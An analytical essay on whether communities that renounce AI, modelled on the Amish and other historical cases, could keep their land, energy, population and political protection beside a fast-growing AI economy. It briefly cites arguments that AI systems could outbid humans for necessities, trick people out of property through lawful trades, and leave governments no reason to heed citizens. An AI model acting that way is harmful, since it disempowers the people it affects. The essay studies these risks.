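Giving every objector a veto would be impossible. Every car makes crossing the road slightly more dangerous, so a single person who disliked cars could ban them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested a more workable test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Cars endanger Amish families on the road. A family whose buggy was hit might disagree, but the Amish arguably gain from the system as a whole, since they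 also ride in hired vans and sell furniture to customers who drive.

AI could pass the same test for some abstainers if it produced medicines that they were willing to use. It would be harder to argue that the Sentinelese benefit, because they receive nothing. Even for people who benefit, a new drug may not make up for a serious chance of extinction, and they had no part in setting the terms.

Nozick considered whether people should be compensated for the risks that others impose on them. The owner of a noisy data center can buy the neighbors thicker windows, but after extinction nobody would be left to compensate. Even if the developers paid in advance, a family that wouldn't accept the risk at any price would still have to bear it.

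People who refuse a technology can impose risks as well. An unvaccinated Amish child may give measles to a baby in the next town who is too young for the vaccine, and New York restricted the parents' freedom to protect other people. The same reasoning would allow a government to restrict a company whose AI endangered people who had never bought it. The danger from measles is much easier to judge, because doctors have counted its victims for more than a century, while estimates of the danger from superintelligence range from negligible to near certain. In Alexander's archipelago, UniGov would have to choose among those estimates before any colony could switch on a superintelligence, and the colonists who had given up computers would have to trust its choice.

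## Whether a low-tech zone can hold against richer and stronger neighbors

Even if everyone in a low-tech zone agreed to its rules and could freely leave, the zone would still have to survive beside people who kept the technology and probably grew richer from it. The table compares how the real cases have fared. It omits the Moriori because they had renounced killing rather than a technology.

| Case | Boundary | Enforcer | Main leak | Main pressure | Outcome |
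|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Order Amish | Church membership | The congregation | Cell phones | Land prices and outside customers | Growing, but most no longer farm |
| Japan's gun controls | Coasts and checkpoints | The shogunate and villages | Unregistered guns | American warships | Regime fell 15 years after the ships came |
| North Sentinel Island | The sea and an exclusion zone | The islanders and India | Infections | Uninvited visitors | Still isolated |
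| Green Bank radio rules | Distance from the telescope | Observatory staff | Home Wi-Fi | Residents' need for phones and internet | Weakening |
| European crop bans | National borders | National governments | Imported soy feed | Cheaper meat and milk | Fields restricted, feed allowed |
| City bans on data centers | City limits | Zoning officials | AI services from elsewhere | Lost tax revenue | Some adopted, some vetoed |
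| American chip controls | Lists of countries and companies | The Commerce Department | Smuggled and rented chips | Chinese demand | Heavy smuggling |

Only Japan gave way to military force. The Amish and the Sentinelese each live inside a much stronger country that defends their land, and Japan had no dangerous neighbor for two centuries. The other boundaries have held best where people gave up little by refusing the technology, as with a corn that few European farmers wanted, and worst where they had to do without something useful every day, as with Wi-Fi near the telescope.

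None of these places has yet had to live beside an economy in which machines do nearly all the work.

### The self-sufficiency argument

The hopeful view is that a neighbor's wealth can't hurt people who don't depend on that neighbor. If the members of a zone keep their land, energy and skills, they can always produce what they produced before, however rich everyone else becomes.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives an economist's version of this argument, using a model in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. If 1% of the workforce moved into what Restrepo calls a "no-AGI zone" and worked exactly as people did before AI, they could still produce as much as they did then, say $10 billion worth of goods a year. In a competitive market, wages equal what workers add to output, so if the AI economy paid these people only $8 billion, moving them into the zone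 would raise total output by $2 billion. But in a competitive market, any move that raised output would already have happened, so their wages outside the zone must be at least $10 billion.

Restrepo uses the imaginary zone to show that AI can't make workers poorer as a group, although particular workers may earn less. Workers as a group would earn at least as much outside such a zone, so they would have no collective financial reason to live in one.

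The proof makes two assumptions that might not hold for a real zone. The first is that a small group can produce in proportion to its size. That may be true of wheat, but 1% of a country's workers can't run 1% of an antibiotics factory. The second is that only labor and computing power are scarce. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if output also depends on another scarce input, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it.

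Land and energy are the obvious candidates. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* represents an economy's output as

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*,

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* labor, *K* capital such as machines and buildings, and *W* land. The exponents add up to 1. Say they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If AI multiplies both labor and capital by 1,000 while the amount of land stays the same, wages change by a factor of 1,000^−0.1, which cuts them in half. Technology would have to double productivity just to keep them level.

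Epoch AI thinks technology might keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In its essay, Epoch AI guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Before AI, wages could not stay that low for long, because workers would starve and the survivors could demand more. That limit disappears once machines can replace workers. People might still live comfortably on investments, welfare or charity.

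Restrepo is more optimistic, partly because AI could help expand the supply of land and energy. He also calculates that wages and rents together would rise even without that expansion. For a zone, this makes land ownership more important than wages. If land becomes very valuable, a farmer who owns her fields is richer than before, while the tenant next door may have to leave.

Low wages outside the zone would matter to a family that sells furniture, though hardly to one that eats what it grows. In Restrepo's model, nobody pays a worker more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. He thinks people might keep some kinds of work, including crafts, because the economy can grow without more of that work. But their pay would stay below the cost of using a computer and would not rise with the rest of the economy.

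### Land, fuel and taxes

Data center developers already offer far more for farmland than farming is likely to earn. BGR's *Pennsylvania Farmer Turns Down Nearly $16 Million Offer From Data Center Developers* reports that Mervin Raudabaugh refused about $60,000 an acre for his 261 acres. A Kentucky family turned down more than $43,000 an acre in an area where land averaged about $6,000, but other families nearby sold. Jacobs's *Farmers are rejecting massive offers as AI data centers hunt for land* describes an investor who paid $615 million for fewer than 100 acres in northern Virginia that had sold for $57 million four years earlier.

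New data centers use little land in total. Jacobs cites a projection that they will need about 40,000 acres worldwide over five years, roughly the land area of Washington, D.C. But developers look for sites with plenty of electricity and water, so demand is concentrated, and a zone beside a large power plant would face it long before a zone in the desert.

One owner's refusal to sell doesn't bind the next owner. In a zone of 200 farms where 2% of the remaining owners sell each year, perhaps to pay a debt or because an heir prefers the money, about 109 farms would be left after 30 years. Some owners are eager to sell. Tom's Hardware's *Ex-farm bureau chief invites AI data center developers to buy his land* reports one man's argument that a blocked $6.3 billion project will move to willing neighbors. A community that only wants to keep its own fields would be content to see the project move,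 but it would have to live with a member who had missed out on a fortune.

Faster growth outside would make such offers easier to raise. If the zone's economy grows 1% a year and the outside economy grows 20%, the gap between them widens in 30 years by a factor of

(1.20 ÷ 1.01)³⁰ ≈ 176.

If an outside economy starts at 100 times the size of the zone's, and the zone's land is worth five years of the zone's income, outsiders would at first need 18 days of their output to buy all the land. After 30 years, they would need about two and a half hours of output.

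Growth of 20% a year, which doubles an economy in almost four years, would be extraordinary for a rich country. If the outside economy grew 3% a year instead, the gap would widen only 1.8-fold, and communities have lived with much larger differences. But Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that AGI could make the economy double in months.

Richer neighbors can't buy land from people who won't sell, but they can drive up the price of other things those people need. Medicines and machine-made goods might get cheaper for the zone, while anything that uses scarce land or energy could get more expensive. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people couldn't afford necessities, even in a booming economy. A household that spends 10% of its income on diesel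 would need half its income to buy the same amount if the price rose fivefold. They add that producers might stop making some goods as human customers came to control less of the money. A farmer might then be unable to find parts for a diesel engine at any price.

Even a village that feeds itself needs outside money to pay taxes. At a property tax rate of 1%, the owner of a 100-acre farm worth $6,000 an acre owes $6,000 a year. If an assessor revalues the land at the $43,000 an acre that developers would pay, she owes $43,000, possibly more than the farm earns. She may then have to sell even though she wants to stay.

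### The fate of Britain's horses

Britain's working horses are a warning to anyone who relies on wages. Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes Clark's account of them at length. Railways had taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines had taken over driving machinery, yet the number of working horses peaked only in 1901. They still plowed fields, pulled canal boats and worked in mines. Then the internal combustion engine spread, and by 1924 more than a third of them were gone. (Clark's figures are for England, although Sotala and Yampolskiy give them for Britain.)

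A forecaster in 1900 could have predicted that horses would stay in work because a century of engines had not replaced them. The forecast would have failed because a new engine could do most of the jobs horses still had. People who expect AI to create as many jobs as it destroys are relying on a similar record.

*What about the horses*, a LessWrong discussion, raises the objection that people, unlike horses, can use technology and capital, and produce more with better tools. One reply is that tools would help people only until AI outperformed them at everything, because an employer could then run another AI for less than the minimum wage. The objection is weaker for a low-tech zone than for anyone else, since its members have given up many of the tools. A cabinetmaker with a compressed-air saw who competes with an automated factory is closer to the horse's position than the factory's owner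 is.

The horses were also vulnerable because they owned nothing. If they had owned their pasture, and courts had upheld their title, it would have mattered much less that their work no longer paid for their feed. A zone's residents can own land, so their safety depends largely on whether they can keep it.

### Ways to keep the land and pay for the rest

One remedy is for a land preservation program to buy the right to develop a farm, as one did with Raudabaugh's. After refusing the developers, he accepted $1.9 million, about $7,200 an acre, from a program that voters had approved. He still owns the land and can sell it, but no later owner may use it for anything except agriculture. The program paid about 12% of what the developers had offered, so it appeals mainly to owners who already want their land to remain a farm.

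A zone could go further and make its land inalienable, for example by putting it in a trust that is barred from selling it. This would also protect residents from being outwitted. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that much smarter AIs could trick people into a series of trades that respected their property rights and still left them with almost nothing. A farmer can't sign away land that she has no power to sell, but she also can't sell her share to pay for a new life elsewhere. The trust would therefore need to give money to people who leave, or they would be as poor as the men who lost their case against the Hutterite colony.

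The strength of a ban on selling land depends on the government behind it. American Indian tribes' holdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887, when Congress began dividing reservations into individual plots, to about 48 million in 1934. BGR notes that data center developers also obtain land through eminent domain, a government's power to force a sale.

The zone could reserve energy as well. A zone of 50,000 people who use an average of one kilowatt each needs 50 megawatts. Jacobs reports that a data center project in Mason County, Kentucky, has applied for 2,200 megawatts, nearly double the capacity of the local power plant. A zone that had to bid against such a customer would probably lose. A legal right to the first 50 megawatts would protect it, and that is only about 2% of what the project applied for. The right would also have to fix the price, or the zone might be unable to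 afford the power.

To deal with rising tax bills, governments can assess farmland by what it earns as farmland, as American states commonly do.

Subsidy is the one remedy that gets easier as the gap widens. In the 30-year example, doubling the zone's income would cost outsiders 1% of their output at the start and about 0.006% at the end, because of the same growth that makes the zone easy for them to buy. But they could stop paying, as they could with Toffler's enclaves.

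Investing in the outside economy would be more dependable. If a fund earned 20% a year and nobody withdrew anything, $1,000 for each resident would become about $237,000 in 30 years. Residents would then live partly on the profits of machines they had banned, which some might find hard to accept. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Millidge's warning that capital doesn't secure lasting power. English landed aristocrats were rich when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. A zone might accept the same outcome, though, because losing influence is much less serious than losing its land.

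### How many people can leave

A zone can keep all its land and still fail if its young people move away. If each couple has *n* children and a share *r* of them stay, the next generation is at least as large as the last only when

*n* × *r* ÷ 2 ≥ 1.

The table shows the smallest share of children who must stay, and how a zone's population changes over five generations if it starts at 10,000 and 85% of children stay. It assumes that everyone who stays has a family and that nobody moves in.

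| Children per couple | Share who must stay | Size after five generations at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33% | 1,078,000 |
| 4 | 50% | 142,000 |
| 3 | 67% | 33,700 |
| 2 | 100% | 4,400 |

The Amish have about six children per couple, far more than they need to maintain their numbers. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* reports that they grew from about 5,000 in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013, even though many left and no outside barrier stopped them. Most zones could absorb far fewer departures. Toffler's tired office workers would probably have about as many children as other office workers, so their enclaves would shrink unless new people kept arriving.

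Recruitment alone can sustain a community. Monasteries have lasted for centuries by attracting adults, without having children. A zone where couples have two children and 85% of them stay would need newcomers to make up 15% of each generation to keep its population steady. It would have to find people who want a quiet life and can also do the work.

Growing wealth outside could make more people leave the zone, but only if they could get some of it. If Restrepo is right that wages stop keeping up with the economy, a young woman who leaves with no shares in an AI company may gain little from the boom. If Epoch AI's more pessimistic forecast came true, she might be better off on her parents' farm, and outsiders might ask to join her there. People would have the most reason to leave if the outside society paid every resident a generous income. A welfare system designed to protect people from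 AI could empty a low-tech zone faster than AI itself would, unless the zone's members could collect the same payment at home.

### Hanson's forecast

Hanson applies this kind of arithmetic to the whole world in *The Insular Fertile Future*. Birth rates have been falling for centuries, and if the population halved every two generations, it would fall from seven billion to zero in roughly 1,600 years. He thinks a different outcome is more likely, because groups that have many children will make up a growing share of the people who remain. But large families add little to a group if the children leave, so the groups that grow in the long run will also be *insular*, meaning that they keep outside culture from drawing their young people away.

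In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson expects the world economy to begin shrinking in about 40 years and innovation to pause for several centuries. *Bow To Our Future Overlords* adds that groups like the Amish would then have an advantage, because rejecting new technology does little harm when hardly any is appearing, and producing on a small scale is less of a disadvantage when large markets are shrinking. Hanson compares these groups to the early Christians, who in his account outbred the rest of the Roman Empire. He advises people who value modern knowledge to start putting it into simple, separate pieces that these groups might want to keep, because medieval monks probably threw away much of what offended them.

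If the Amish kept doubling every 20 years, today's 421,200 would become about 108 million in 160 years. A commenter on Hanson's essay objected that 300 million Amish could not all live in small rural communities. Either they would run out of affordable space and have fewer children, or they would move to cities and encounter the culture they had avoided. The Amish move from farming to workshops suggests that they can adapt to some crowding, but they made that move while still living among other Amish.

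*I don’t think the Amish are the future of America* attributes high Amish fertility to keeping women at home and poorly educated. That is too simple an explanation of why people stay, but it identifies a weakness in the forecast. A group whose growth depends on limiting what girls can do might grow more slowly if it gave them enough schooling to have a real choice about leaving.

Hanson predicted the decline only if neither full AGI nor an end to aging arrived first, and that exception may matter more than any of these objections. Now that AI is proving famous theorems, a centuries-long pause in innovation looks much less likely. In Restrepo's model, an economy with AGI can keep growing while its population shrinks, because computers do the scientific work. If Hanson is right about births and Restrepo about growth, groups like the Amish could eventually make up most of humanity but own very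 little of the world's wealth.

Such groups would also have to survive while they were small. Hanson warns that the declining majority might force them to adopt its customs, and that their birth rates might then fall too.

### When the state no longer needs people

A growing population gives a zone more votes, but these help only as long as the government has to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people largely because they depend on them for taxes, labor and military service. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights. As evidence, they point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, so they need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

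AI could put every government in this position. Companies run by AI would pay most of the taxes, and automated police and armies would replace people who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues emphasize that this could happen without any machine seizing power. Elections could continue while officials relied more and more on AI to advise them and to write and apply the laws. Citizens might live well and still have little influence. In the worst case, they would be unable to afford food or to make anyone care.

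Asking the government to protect people from the economy may only shift the problem to the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a state taxes AI companies to support everyone else, citizens come to depend on the state while it stops depending on them. This applies especially to a zone that lives on a subsidy.

A low-tech zone already survives more because its neighbors tolerate it than because they need it. The Amish, for example, are pacifists who don't serve as soldiers, and no government would collapse without their taxes. Judges and voters outside the community protect them because they think the Amish should be protected. If those people lost their influence, the Amish would lose that protection even if their own settlements hadn't changed.

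A whole country that restricted AI would lack even this protection. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if some countries gave up AI's economic benefits to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies might be the ones where people had the least say. Those countries could then pressure the others, as American warships once pressured Japan.

Some rich majorities, however, have protected weak minorities for generations without needing them. India gains nothing obvious from the Sentinelese, yet it arrests people who land on their island. In 1961 American tax collectors seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who refused for religious reasons to pay Social Security tax. Many Americans were outraged, and in 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from the tax, though the Amish had little power to demand this.

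According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Hanson has compared humanity's future to retirement. Young workers could join together and take retired people's savings, but they don't. The comparison is imperfect because retired people vote and workers expect to be old one day, while neither AI systems nor their owners would expect to end up in a low-tech zone.

In most of these cases, the majority also gave up very little by protecting the minority. Hardly anyone wanted to farm North Sentinel Island, and Byler's tax bill made no difference to the federal budget. Protection has been less reliable where outsiders wanted the land, as the loggers in Peru and the breakup of American Indian reservations show. An expanding AI economy would make land more tempting to take, but it would also make any one reserve a smaller sacrifice. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger, since the people who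 broke up the reservations were also rich enough to leave them alone.

Governments can stay responsive for reasons other than dependence on their citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Citizens may therefore keep the rights they won while their government depended on them, even after that dependence ends. But Norway's officials, judges and soldiers are still people, so its case isn't evidence of what would happen if machines did those jobs.

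The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes in a critique of this and similar scenarios. If AI stopped improving while governments still needed human workers and soldiers, governments would have a practical reason to listen to them.

A zone that takes the danger seriously should get its legal protections early, while legislators still need votes. A land trust, a guaranteed power supply and an investment fund would be easier to obtain now than after outsiders start bidding for the land. The Amish usually watch a technology's effects for years before deciding about it. That has worked well for telephones, but if a zone waited to see how AI changed governments, there might be nobody left who would protect it.
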